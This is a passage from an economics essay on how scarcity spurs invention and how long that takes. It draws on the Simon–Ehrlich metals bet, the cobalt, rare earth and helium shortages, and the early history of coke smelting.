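The clear change of pace fits the theory well, but it does not measure invention alone. Output per unit of energy also rises when people buy smaller cars of an existing design, or spend more on services and less on steel. Hassler and colleagues acknowledge that a shift towards services could look like energy-saving technology, but they found a similar, less sharp change within manufacturing, which suggests that services are only part of the explanation. Because they drew one trend line before 1973 and another after it, their estimates show a break around the first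 oil shock but not whether the response took one year or five. The second trend also covers the late 1980s and the 1990s, when energy was much cheaper, and the gains did not reverse. Many of the changes must have been worth keeping at lower prices, as with Hicks's second kind of induced invention.

Technology for capital and labour improved more slowly when energy-saving technology improved faster. Hassler and colleagues attribute this to firms dividing a fixed amount of research between the two. In the long run of their model, the trade-off between the two growth rates depends on energy's share of total costs. If that share is 5%, slowing growth in the technology for capital and labour by 0.1 percentage points lets energy-saving technology grow about 1.9 points faster.

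Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson estimate that directed research will hold the long-run share of fossil energy to around 7% of output, with consumption growing by about 1.9% a year. Without directed research, the share would rise towards 100%. These projections assume that the trade-off of the past sixty years will continue and that nobody develops a new source of energy. Their later model of the world economy, in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2022), again combines very little substitution in the short run with much more in the long run.

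### From patent to market

The lag between a price rise and a rise in patents measures how soon inventors start to file ideas, not how long users wait for a product. The two periods can differ especially widely in the British data, because Hanlon counted preliminary applications. According to Hanlon's 2015 supplement to the cotton study, these needed only basic information about the invention, and the applicant then had six months to supply a full specification.

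Most of the patents proved to be worth little. Owners had to pay £50 after three years and £100 after seven to keep a patent in force, when even the £25 application fee was substantial. Just under 18% of patents survived the first payment and about 6% the second. Patents for Indian cotton machinery that survived three years also increased during the war, which suggests that the rush included useful inventions, although the increase was not significant in the more cautious test. Patent counts also miss inventions that nobody patented. Only about 30% of the manufacturing machinery at the Great Exhibition of 1851 was patented, though Parliament made patents much cheaper the following year.

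The time from patent to product varies too much to assume a standard lag. Dobson & Barlow already had a factory that could make its new cotton gin, and seems to have gone from patenting it to selling it in about a month. Bergius's process for making petrol from coal had no such factory and took fourteen years. A rise in patents two years after a shortage could therefore come just before a solution or more than a decade before one.

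Meanwhile, users adapt using existing technology. A separate working paper by Popp (1998), *The Effect of New Technology on Energy Consumption*, used patents in 13 energy-intensive industries to simulate a 10% energy tax. In the short run, firms saved more energy by switching to other inputs than through new inventions. In the long run, inventions saved much more because each year's research added to that of earlier years. Popp estimated the median long-run saving from one new patent at nearly $9 million.

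The economists Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins found a similar difference in Sears catalogues, which list the home appliances on sale each year. According to *Fueling the innovative process*, a paper about car patents and oil prices, they found that higher energy prices led makers to offer more of the efficient models that were already feasible, but had little effect on the overall pace of technical change. A patent count would therefore have missed much of the reason that shoppers saw more efficient appliances within a few years.

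Patent data also arrive too late to show how inventors responded to a recent shortage. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2024) studied how natural gas prices affect inventors of clean energy technology. They used the spring 2022 edition of a patent database, which they warned was incomplete for any year after 2019. Economists have had time to study patents filed after the rare earth shortage of 2010, but patents alone cannot show how many manufacturers changed their magnets.

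## What did the Simon–Ehrlich wager test?

Current metal prices are easy to look up, while patents take years to reach the databases, so people who argue that technology reliably overcomes scarcity tend to rely on prices. Their favourite example is a bet on the prices of five metals that the economist Julian Simon won against the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1990.

### Two views of scarcity

Ehrlich became famous with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which warned that population was outgrowing food and other resources. He told Congress and the press that over-consumption was bringing on an "age of scarcity", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Bet*. He expected prices to rise as more people competed for a fixed stock of materials.

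In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), Simon argued that growing demand would eventually make materials cheaper. More people with higher incomes push up the price of a material, and the higher price makes it worth looking for new deposits and substitutes. Most who look will fail at their own expense, but some will succeed, and the price will end up lower than before the shortage. People are then better off than if the shortage had never happened, because they keep the new knowledge.

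This last step is a strong claim. Kerosene fits it well, but American wartime synthetic rubber cost more than three times as much as natural rubber had, so any gain came later. Simon also gave no timetable. He accepted that all resources are limited in the short run and wrote only that solutions are "eventually found".

Ehrlich thought economists were ignoring physical limits. He wrote that, to a scientist, their ideas were like the belief that Jack Frost makes the ice patterns on windows, a remark Simon quoted in *Resources and Population* (1996).

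Simon and Ehrlich had to agree on a measure of scarcity before they could bet. In "The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity," the first chapter of his book, Simon argued for price, because buyers care what copper costs, not how much of it is in the ground. He allowed that price can mislead, since a cartel can raise the price of something that is no harder to produce than before, and a government can hold down the price of something scarce.

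### The terms and the cheque

Simon publicly offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials not controlled by governments would not become more expensive in the long run. His opponent could choose any material and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, and Simon then cut the stake to $1,000.

Ehrlich and his colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the metals were worth more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation with the consumer price index, Simon would pay the difference, and if they were worth less, Ehrlich would. Simon took the larger risk, since his possible loss had no limit and Ehrlich's couldn't exceed $1,000.

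The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07, according to the radio reporter David Kestenbaum.

A cheque of that size means the metals had lost 58% of their value, which is hard to reconcile with the official annual averages. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) uses averages from the United States Geological Survey (USGS), which show that tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by 20–24%, while nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper. Even if tin and tungsten had become worthless, Ehrlich would have lost only $400 on them and about $48 on copper. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, which defends Simon, puts the fall of the whole basket at 36%.

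The two sides presumably used other price quotations. For example, chromium fell by 40% after adjusting for inflation, according to one often repeated pair of prices. Simon wins with either set of prices, but the annual averages are easier to compare with other decades.

### Why each metal became cheaper

| Metal | Fall in real price, 1980–90 | Probable main cause | Role of invention |
|---|---|---|---|
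| Tin | more than 60% | end of a price-support scheme | indirect, through earlier thrift |
| Tungsten | more than 60% | exports from China | none apparent |
| Copper | 20–24% | weak demand and cheaper extraction | some, but older than the bet |
| Nickel | slight | end of a short boom | none apparent |
| Chromium | slight | end of a short boom | none apparent |

The International Tin Council, a cartel set up under agreements between governments, bought tin to keep the price high until it ran out of money in 1985. Wellmer and Kürsten (1992) found that the agreements raised the real price until then but significantly reduced consumption. Tilton's can makers help to explain the reduction, because they were already using much less tin and could switch to aluminium. Customers' declining need for tin probably contributed to the council's collapse. The wager's 1980 starting date also helped Simon,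 because the council was still holding the price up then.

Simon had wanted to bet on materials that governments did not control, but they did control tin. By his own rule about cartels, the end of a cartel is weak evidence about scarcity.

The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes the fall in tungsten's price to a flood of metal from China and the collapsing Soviet Union. The Soviet Union broke up fifteen months after the bet ended, so China probably mattered more. Neither country needed new technology to export tungsten.

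Copper is the strongest candidate for a case of invention. The Adam Smith Institute credits solvent extraction and electrowinning, a process that made it possible to use large amounts of copper oxide ore that miners had previously left alone. Acid dissolves the copper out of the ore, an organic solvent separates it from the weak acid, and an electric current deposits it as pure metal. The institute says the first plant opened in 1982. By the usual account, however, one had been running in Arizona since 1968, which would mean that the process was already known when it spread in the 1980s.

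Demand was also weak. In the mid-1980s, the economist Hans Landsberg showed in Resources for the Future's *The Global Slump in Metals* that Western consumption of the major metals had stopped growing around 1972–74. His suggested reasons included slower economic growth, less investment, smaller cars and stronger alloys that let manufacturers use less metal. Ehrlich blamed the doubling of the oil price in 1979 and the recession that followed. The recession can't be the whole explanation, because it ended years before 1990.

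Popular accounts also credit new materials for the result. The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013) mentions optical fibre replacing copper telephone wire and plastic replacing copper pipe. Both changes were real, but buyers had been moving away from copper well before the bet. Landsberg, drawing on Tilton's research, found that the amount of copper used per dollar of output fell faster before 1974 than in the following decade. New mines had little to do with the result either, at least in Chile, where The Northern Miner's *Tougher times ahead for metals markets* forecast that much of the new capacity would open only in 1991.

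Ehrlich lost on nickel and chromium because of price falls in a single year, 1990. Both metals, which are used mainly in stainless steel, would have been more expensive than in 1980 if the bet had ended in 1989. The real price of base metals as a group fell 21% in 1990, according to The Northern Miner.

If the basket fell by 36% at annual average prices, Ehrlich would have lost $360. Tin and tungsten account for at least $240 of this. Copper, the only metal with a clear case that new technology lowered its price, accounts for about $48, and part of that came from weak demand. The Adam Smith Institute replies that Simon was not just lucky, because cartels break up and new producers enter the market often enough to bring prices down in the long run. That is a fair defence of Simon, who counted thrift, new supplies and recycling among the ways people respond to scarcity, but it means his win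 is almost no evidence of how quickly people invent.

### Would Simon have won in other decades?

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, replayed the bet for every starting year from 1900. They used inflation-adjusted USGS prices for the same five metals up to 2008 and assumed a purchase of equal dollar amounts of each in the starting year. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 ten-year periods (61.6%), with an average gain of 12.8%. He would also have won 50 of the 84 25-year periods. The decade of the actual bet was among the fifteen worst for him, and the best was 1998 to 2008.

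The 99 bets overlap, though. Neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years, so the data contain only ten separate decades. When Our World in Data scored each metal separately by calendar decade, Simon and Ehrlich each won about half the time. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the bet as a financial investment and simulated it many times. Simon won 37% of the simulated bets, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022). The simulation is based on past prices, so it is not independent evidence.

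HumanProgress instead divides each metal's price by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers, which gives the working time needed to buy it. On this measure, Simon wins 54.2% of 110 ten-year periods ending between 1910 and 2019, and the time needed to buy the basket fell by 87% between 1900 and 2019. HumanProgress also drops the years when the United States was at war, because the original contract had a war clause, and this raises Simon's share to 69.9%. But the dropped years include the War on Terror, which overlaps with the commodity boom that favoured Ehrlich most.

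The working time needed to buy a metal measures its affordability well, but is a poor guide to whether it has become scarcer relative to other goods. If wages grow 2% a year faster than prices in general, a metal with a constant inflation-adjusted price will take half as much working time to buy after 35 years.

Prices over a century are better evidence than the count of wins. Our World in Data finds that four of the five metals cost about as much in recent decades as in 1900, after inflation. Chromium is the exception, but even its 2020 price matched its 1900 price. Our World in Data also cites Martin Stuermer, who found mineral prices "basically trend-less" since 1840. According to the Hoover Institution, an earlier study by Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse found that the real prices of eleven of thirteen minerals fell between 1870 and 1956.

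By a rough calculation using average exchange prices for 2024, copper was about 10% more expensive than in 1980 after inflation, nickel was about a third cheaper, and tin was about half the price. Tungsten more than doubled in price during 2025, after China restricted tungsten exports.

Flat prices count against Ehrlich's prediction, but they don't quite support Simon's either, since he expected each shortage to leave a material cheaper than before. They are still impressive, because the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. Over about 120 years, copper output doubled roughly every 23 years and nickel output every 15. Miners and inventors kept up with that pace, but nothing in the record tests what would happen to prices if demand for these metals doubled every year or two.

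### The bet Simon declined

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, that fifteen trends would get worse over ten years. The trends included global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air, tropical forest and cropland per person. Simon refused. He compared the offer to predicting that Olympic athletes would perform better and then being asked to bet on the condition of the track. *The Simon-Ehrlich bet* (Collins, 2011) gives his full reply.

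Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again*, found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the fifteen indicators and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With data from later years, Simon would have won three. He would also have won nearly all the measures of human welfare he had said he preferred, such as life expectancy and food supply, though not skin cancer. Some of the fifteen were odd signs of decline. For example, people burn less firewood as they get richer, as Bet On It's *Truth Serum* notes.

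James Salzman, an environmental lawyer and friend of Ehrlich's, draws a lesson from the two bets in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written after Ehrlich's death that March. Ehrlich had told him that he knew too little economics in 1980 to see how well markets bring down commodity prices. But nobody buys or sells a stable climate, so its scarcity doesn't raise a price, and inventors have no reason to respond unless a government creates one. Induced innovation as Hicks described it needs a price, or something that has the same effect, such as a blockade or a subsidy.

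Simon made another bet in 1996, that timber would become cheaper over five years. He paid up after one year because he expected to lose.

### What prices show about speed

The Simon–Ehrlich wager compared metal prices on two dates ten years apart, so it did not test how long new technology took to relieve scarcity. A metal's price could have tripled for eight years, ruining the factories that depended on it, and Simon could still have won if a substitute arrived in the ninth. The price could also have fallen throughout the decade because of an invention that had taken forty years to develop.

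Prices also move ahead of events, as Simon pointed out. Traders who expect a shortage buy early and raise today's price, so they need not wait decades for a profit. The price can also fall before a substitute is available if traders expect one. Hanlon used this to explain the early recovery of Indian cotton. A high price can therefore occur even when a substitute is nearly ready.

A price swing can also result from panic. In 1974, after the oil embargo, Japanese buyers stocked up on copper, iron ore, coking coal and other materials, and later tried to get out of their contracts. Copper reached $1.51 a pound in London that spring, then quickly returned to about 60 cents. The price fell too quickly for many people to have developed new ways to do without copper.

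Commodity price booms usually end too soon for invention to be the cause. Economists who date them month by month typically find that booms last two or three years and slumps somewhat longer. The United States took about two or three years to build a synthetic rubber industry, even with a known process and emergency funding, and BASF needed much longer to get from Haber's contract to a working ammonia plant. Most booms must therefore end for other reasons, such as producers opening idle mines or buyers using up stocks, cutting back or switching to something already on sale.

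Prices also move in much longer swings. According to the political website Daily Kos, one index of commodity prices mostly fell from 1900 to 1920, rose until the late 1970s and fell again until 2000. Those swings are long enough for inventors to develop a substitute from nothing, but they also span wars, depressions and oil embargoes, so finding out how long a particular substitute took requires dating its development directly.

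## How have manufacturers responded to mineral shortages since the 1970s?

The cobalt shortage after the 1978 fighting in Zaire and the rare earth shortage after China restricted exports in 2010 are well enough documented to date what individual firms did. In both, one country dominated the supply, political events disrupted it, and the price rose more than fourfold before falling by half or more. A third shortage, of helium, began in March 2026 and was still continuing in November.

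### Cobalt after the invasion of Shaba

Cobalt keeps alloys strong at high temperatures and makes good magnets. In the 1970s American firms used it in jet engines, loudspeakers, cutting tools, paint, chemical catalysts and ceramics. The United States mined none, and Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, mined nearly half of the world's supply.

*Material Availability and the Supply Chain*, by Alonso, Field and colleagues, describes how the cobalt shortage began. In 1975 civil war in Angola closed the railway that carried Zaire's cobalt to the coast, but sales from the American defence stockpile made up for the delays. In 1976 the American government stopped those sales and decided to double the stockpile. In May 1978 about 5,000 rebels invaded the mining province of Shaba and cut its main power line, and a large mine flooded. About 200 of the 2,500 Europeans there died, many of them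 mining specialists, and the rest left.

Zaire's cobalt mines lost power for only five days, and the one that flooded took two months to return to full capacity. The country produced more cobalt in 1978 than in an average year from 1975 to 1977. Even so, the price rose from $5.20 a pound in 1977 to $25 in February 1979, and dealers charged $45 or more. Industry was booming, shipments arrived late, and buyers panicked. Barbera (1982) adds in *Cobalt*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, that these conditions let Zaire, which set the world price, raise it. By May 1982 the price had fallen to $12.50.

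Manufacturers made the cobalt shortage worse by buying more instead of using their stocks. They usually kept enough for four to six months, which would have covered a short stoppage. The only American dealer in Zairian cobalt was already rationing its customers, and Alonso and colleagues think this may have prolonged the disruption.

Recycling was the fastest way to save cobalt. Firms recovered 507,000 pounds from scrap in 1977 and 1,036,000 in 1978. By 1980 scrap met 6.9% of American cobalt consumption, up from 2.8% in 1977. These figures are probably too low because not every firm reported. Much of the scrap came from jet engine parts, and engine makers also changed their machining methods to waste less metal.

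Toolmakers took longer to reduce the cobalt in cutting tools, where it cements together hard grains of tungsten carbide. By 1981, after some applied research, they had cut the cobalt content from about 10% to 7%.

Magnet makers could use materials they already knew. The usual magnet in a loudspeaker or small motor was alnico, an alloy of aluminium, nickel and cobalt. Many loudspeaker makers had already switched to ceramic magnets, which contain barium and iron but no cobalt, when cobalt prices rose in the late 1950s. By 1980 virtually all car radios used them too. Where size and weight mattered, manufacturers adopted magnets made of cobalt and a rare earth, which were stronger and so needed less cobalt.

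Jet engines were the hardest case. Engineers "rediscovered" older alloys with little or no cobalt, but changing an engine part requires extensive testing, so they did not finish introducing these alloys until 1981. Faster alloy design, with AI for example, would not have shortened that delay. Newly developed cobalt-free alloys were just reaching the market in 1982.

Engine makers also had little reason to hurry. A military engine contained about 900 pounds of cobalt and cost $3–4 million, so even at $100 a pound the cobalt would have been less than 3% of the price. They could outbid other buyers, and cobalt use in transport rose from an average of 3.5 million pounds a year in 1975–77 to 5.8 million in 1979–81. Over the same period, the electrical industry cut its use from 4.4 million to 2.8 million, and ceramics makers cut theirs from 1.8 million to 0.6 million.

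Barbera estimated how much the price rise reduced each use compared with what firms would have bought without it. The table also lists his long-run price elasticities, which measure the percentage change in use after a 1% rise in price.

| Use | Estimated reduction, 1976–80 | Long-run price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Ceramics | 38% | −0.37 |
| Machinery, including cutting tools | 24% | −0.27 |
| Magnets and electrical parts | 22% | −0.41 |
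| Paints | 15% | −0.63 |
| Jet engines and gas turbines | 10% | −0.17 |
| Chemical catalysts | 6% | −0.10 |
| All uses | 19% | −0.32 |

The reductions are measured against what cobalt use would have been had it kept pace with each industry's output, as it did in the early 1970s. They therefore include some changes unrelated to the price, such as the move to water-based paints. The elasticities for engines were not statistically significant.

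Barbera also estimated first-year elasticities of −0.12 for magnets and −0.03 for engines. So less than a third of the eventual response came within a year in magnets, and less than a fifth in engines. At the overall long-run elasticity, a permanent price rise from $5.50 to $25 would cut use by about 38%, twice the reduction he found.

New mines could not open in time to ease the shortage. Two American deposits attracted investors in 1980, but mines there would have taken three or four years to open and needed a price of at least $20 a pound. The investors gave up when the price fell. Zambia did open a new refinery in December 1979, nineteen months after the invasion.

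### From cobalt magnets to neodymium magnets

The most important invention of the period appeared after the price of cobalt had fallen. In 1983 two groups, one led by Masato Sagawa in Japan and the other at General Motors, announced strong magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron. They contained no cobalt, and neodymium, a rare earth, was then cheap. By the usual account, factories were making the magnets by the mid-1980s, five to seven years after the 1978 invasion of Zaire's Shaba province.

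High cobalt prices gave both companies a reason to develop the magnets, but their research built on earlier ideas. Sagawa traced his idea to a scientific meeting in January 1978, four months before the invasion, so the invention was partly autonomous in Hicks's sense.

Neodymium magnets later spread to hard disks, headphones, wind turbines and electric cars, and magnets now use nearly nine-tenths of all neodymium. Manufacturers had turned to neodymium to solve a supply problem in Zaire, but almost all of it would come from China.

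### Rare earths after 2010

The rare earths are seventeen metals that occur together in ore and are hard to separate. By 2010 China supplied more than 90% of them. Its labour was cheap, its environmental rules were lax, and its largest rare earth mine also sold iron ore, which helped cover its costs.

China cut its rare earth export quota in July 2010, from about 50,000 tonnes the previous year to about 30,000. In September Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim, and Japanese importers reported that shipments had stopped. China denied imposing an embargo. Japanese customs data show no obvious pattern, but the trade was so small that part of one ship's cargo could have hidden a stoppage. Japanese firms believed there was an embargo and acted accordingly.

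ETN REDMUD's *Are Chinese policies disrupting the REE supply chain?* reports that rare earth prices rose 700% within a couple of months in 2011. *Framework for resilience in material supply chains*, by Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues, puts the rise in neodymium at about tenfold and notes that the price fell almost to normal within months, although China had not lifted the restrictions. Commonly quoted export prices suggest a slower fall. Neodymium oxide cost about $20 a kilogram in 2009, averaged about $230 in 2011, and still averaged about $120 in 2012.

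As in 1978, buyers began by hoarding. Santoku, a Japanese rare earth company, had stored a year's supply of waste from grinding magnets, which had not been worth recycling at the old prices. When the crisis came, its customers asked it to build up a two-year supply instead of using what it had.

Oil refiners were among the quickest to change materials. They use rare earths in the catalysts that break up heavy oil. Because they replace these catalysts continually, they could try a new formula without rebuilding anything. Catalyst makers were selling versions with little or no rare earth by early 2011, within months of the export cut.

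Magnet makers took longer to adapt. Neodymium magnets lose strength when hot, so makers of hybrid car motors added dysprosium, a scarcer rare earth. The loss begins at the edges of the tiny crystals that make up the magnet. Japanese companies had already found that if they coated a finished magnet with dysprosium and heated it, the metal seeped in along the crystal edges, where it was most effective. This needed much less dysprosium than mixing it into the whole magnet. Hitachi Metals was offering motor magnets with reduced dysprosium by April 2013, about two and a half years after the crisis began.

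Manufacturers did not manage to do without dysprosium altogether until 2016, when Honda announced a hybrid car motor whose magnets contained no heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium. In 2018, Toyota announced a magnet that contained no dysprosium and up to 50% less neodymium, but it expected to need years more before using the magnet in the motors that drive its cars.

By October 2013, most of the Japanese projects to reduce rare earth use had achieved savings. In 2014 a Japanese trade association reported that demand for some rare earths had not recovered, even though the market was back to normal. Some of the lost demand had other causes. LED lamps, for example, need much less yttrium than fluorescent tubes and would have spread anyway.

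Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues (2017) later measured these responses in *Novel Indicators for the Quantification of Resilience in Critical Material Supply Chains*, using a timeline of events and interviews with firms along the supply chain. According to the published summary, substitution reached about 10% of demand a year, and production outside China grew by about 4% of the market a year. Together these brought the system back to normal in about two years, but the crisis led to little recycling.

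Cobalt recycling had doubled in one year, in sharp contrast to rare earth recycling. One likely reason is that engine makers had large, identifiable pieces of cobalt scrap on their own premises, while rare earths leave the factory a few grams at a time in headphones and computers owned by millions of people.

Mines outside China also had a head start. The Australian company Lynas already had a deposit, as well as a half-built processing plant in Malaysia, and it was producing by early 2013. In the United States, Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, but it went bankrupt in 2015 because prices had fallen. Japanese investors later had to rescue Lynas.

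| Step | Cobalt, from May 1978 | Rare earths, from September 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | firms bought more instead of drawing down | firms bought more instead of drawing down |
| Recycling | doubled within a year | little change |
| Using less | carbide tools, up to 3 years | motor magnets, about 2½ years |
| Known substitutes | car radio magnets, 2 years; engine alloys, 3 years | refinery catalysts, a few months |
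| New materials | engine alloys, 4 years; neodymium magnets, 5–7 years | magnets without heavy rare earths, 6 years |
| New supply | Zambian refinery, 19 months | Australian ore, about 2½ years |

The restrictions also changed what inventors worked on. In *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains*, Alfaro and colleagues found that patents and exports rose in industries outside China that depend heavily on rare earths. They argue that such a response can be strong enough to help the foreign firms that a restriction was meant to hold back. These findings fit Acemoglu's model for inputs that are hard to replace.

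The rise in exports is weaker evidence than the patents, because demand for hybrid cars and smartphones was growing at the same time.

The table gives the four dates for three magnets that replaced others.

| Event | Ceramic magnets in car radios | Neodymium magnets in place of cobalt ones | Car motor magnets without heavy rare earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity signal | May 1978 | May 1978 | September 2010 |
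| Demonstration | 1950s | 1983 | 2016 at the latest |
| First plant | 1950s | mid-1980s | 2016 |
| Displacement | 1980 at the latest | probably the 1990s | not reached by 2025 |

### China's controls of 2025

On 4 April 2025, China responded to President Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and of magnets containing them. HumanProgress pointed to 2010 as a case in which market forces, innovation and new suppliers had quickly weakened China's leverage. That was a fair forecast for the next several years, but it did not help firms that needed magnets that spring.

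Exporters now needed a licence for each shipment, and licences were slow to arrive. Chinese magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford and Suzuki each stopped some car production for lack of parts. Shipments recovered by August as China approved more licences, so a political decision ended the worst of the shortage. In October China announced wider controls, then suspended them for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping.

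Fifteen years after the first crisis, carmakers were still vulnerable because they needed Chinese magnets. They had reduced the dysprosium in each motor, but were making many more motors.

In 2025 manufacturers mostly applied for licences, built up stocks and looked for other suppliers. Some already had an alternative. BMW, for example, was selling electric cars whose motors use electromagnets instead of permanent magnets, a design it had adopted years before the controls. In July 2025 the American government guaranteed MP Materials, the new owner of Mountain Pass, a minimum price for its neodymium, much as Germany had guaranteed the price of Leuna's petrol in 1933. MP Materials' second magnet factory is not due to open until 2028.

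The 2025 controls had been in force for about eighteen months by late 2026. Hitachi Metals took longer than that to bring out its low-dysprosium magnets, even though it already had the method, and carmakers choose a motor several years before a model goes on sale. Any effect of the controls on car design is therefore unlikely to show up in sales before the late 2020s.

### Helium after the closure of Hormuz

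Gas companies separate helium from natural gas and ship it as a very cold liquid. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Nearly all of Qatar's helium leaves through the Strait of Hormuz.

The war with Iran cut off this supply. Iranian strikes hit the gas complex at Ras Laffan on 28 February 2026, and QatarEnergy stopped production and suspended its contracts on 2 March. Fighting also closed the strait to most Western shipping. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reports that damage from strikes in March cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14% and could take up to five years to repair. The 14% cut is about 9 million cubic metres, or 5% of world supply. The rest of the loss depended on when Qatar could resume gas exports.

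The helium shortage lasted much longer than six weeks, a best case that one helium consultant had called "highly unlikely". CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) described a continuing shortage in mid-October, seven months after the strikes. In November, about 30% of world supply was still cut off, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

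Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from silicon wafers, to find leaks in vacuum chambers and to carry reactive chemicals. It conducts heat about eight times as well as argon and three times as well as neon. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better, but it burns and reacts with other materials. Marketplace reports that the other unreactive gases would cost far more. Tom's Hardware reports that chipmakers need more helium per wafer as their methods become more advanced.

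The first response was rationing. Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer in March that it would deliver no more than half of the customer's normal monthly demand, and added a surcharge. Prices on the spot market, where buyers without contracts compete for single cargoes, more than doubled.

Moving the remaining helium was also difficult. *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026) reported that the war had stranded about 200 special containers in the strait and that repositioning them could take months. Small expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers, as jet engine makers had done for cobalt, which would leave customers such as hospitals and laboratories short of helium.

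Chipmakers then changed suppliers. South Korea was already approaching American producers in March, and by July Asian buyers were replacing Qatari helium with American helium, as Yu (2026) reports in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*. The drawback is in the title of Wang (2026), *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*.

Taiwan, by contrast, had grown more dependent on a single supplier before the war. It took nearly 88% of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Its chipmakers had not spread their purchases across more suppliers despite years of helium shortages.

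Liquid helium slowly boils away, so firms cannot store years of supply in tanks. Equipment for capturing and reusing it was already on sale before the war, which makes recycling the most likely lasting change. No substitute for helium in cooling wafers has appeared yet, so there are no dates for a demonstration, a first plant or the displacement of helium.

### How many metals have good substitutes?

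Helium is an extreme case, but a survey of metals suggests that complete replacement is rare. In 2015 Thomas Graedel and three colleagues at Yale rated the best available substitute for each major use of 62 metals and similar elements. They found that none had an excellent substitute in every major use. For a dozen, the substitutes for the main uses were inadequate or did not seem to exist.

How quickly manufacturers can replace a metal depends on what they use it for. Ceramics makers could do without most of their cobalt within a few years, while engine makers used more. A shortage can therefore ease long before anyone finds substitutes for the hardest uses, because replacing the metal in easier uses frees up supply. This works only while enough easy uses remain. Once manufacturers have replaced the metal in all of them, the next shortage falls entirely on uses with no good substitute.

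The Yale ratings measure how well a substitute performs, but buyers often accept a worse one. The ceramic magnets in car radios were weaker than alnico, but a radio had room for a bigger magnet. The ratings also cover only substitutes known in 2015. A similar survey in 1975 would probably have found no good cobalt-free replacement for the strongest magnets, but Sagawa and General Motors announced one in 1983.

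## When has scarcity taken decades to produce a substitute?

Historians write about nitrogen fixation, kerosene and wartime rubber because someone found a substitute in each case. They write less about shortages that produced no substitute or ended before anyone finished one. Generalizing from the well-known cases therefore introduces selection bias, because those cases were picked for their outcome.

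Suppose that in three of ten shortages, a substitute displaced the scarce material after five, ten and fifteen years, and that in the other seven, none had done so after forty. Someone who reads only about the three successes will expect a substitute in ten years on average, but the median wait across all ten is more than forty.

Nobody has a complete list of shortages, so the size of the bias is unknown. Slow and failed cases can show what causes delay, but they cannot be used to calculate a better average because they were chosen for being slow.

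### Coke in place of charcoal

Ironmakers heat iron ore with carbon to remove its oxygen. Until the eighteenth century they used charcoal as the carbon source, because the sulphur in raw coal spoils iron on contact. Around 1720, charcoal made up 71% of the cost of pig iron, the crude metal from a blast furnace (Munro 2012, *The Revolution in Metallurgy*).

Historians have long disputed whether wood was really short. T. S. Ashton and John Nef, writing in the 1920s and 1930s, argued that expensive wood had held back English iron until ironmakers learned to use coal. Later historians, led by Michael Flinn, rejected this, and Joel Mokyr wrote that the timber famine "never existed". Peter King's basic objection, in *The Production of the Iron Industry*, a chapter of his 2003 thesis, is that charcoal is renewable, so ironmakers could not exhaust it as miners exhaust a coal seam.

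Even a wood that regrows yields only so much charcoal a year, and charcoal crumbles on long journeys, so a furnace depended on nearby woods. Munro puts the crisis a century later than Nef did. Up to the 1630s, the price of charcoal roughly kept pace with other prices. Between the 1630s and the 1730s it more than doubled, while consumer prices ended where they had begun. These charcoal prices seem to come mostly from town buyers, who paid for transport, so ironmasters with their own woods may have suffered less. Munro accepts that the shortage was regional.

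Output also fits his account. English furnaces made about 23,000 tonnes of pig iron a year in the 1650s and only 26,500 in the 1740s. Demand grew much faster, and by the 1730s imports, mostly Swedish, supplied 57% of the bar iron used in England. Swedish iron sold well even though duties made up more than a third of its English price. Imports therefore kept English buyers supplied with iron while cheap charcoal was scarce in England.

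Inventors tried and failed to smelt iron with coal in the seventeenth century. Abraham Darby succeeded at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire in about 1709 by first baking the coal into coke, which drove off most of the sulphur. His iron cost about £7 a ton, while some charcoal furnaces made it for £5 or £6. It also contained more silicon, which made castings smoother and so suited the cast-iron pots he sold. But 80–90% of demand was for wrought iron, which forges made by burning the impurities out of pig iron, and the extra silicon made this more work.

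For the next forty years hardly anyone copied Darby. Munro counts 22 new charcoal furnaces and no new coke furnaces between the 1720s and the 1740s. Ashton suggested that Darby had kept his method secret, but the historian Charles Hyde found no evidence of this, and Darby wrote openly about the method.

Hyde's own explanation was cost. By the 1730s Darby was producing pig iron for less than £5 a ton, but that was not enough. An ironmaster who already owned a charcoal furnace would replace it only if, for each ton of iron,

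running cost with coke + cost of the new furnace + extra refining cost < running cost with charcoal

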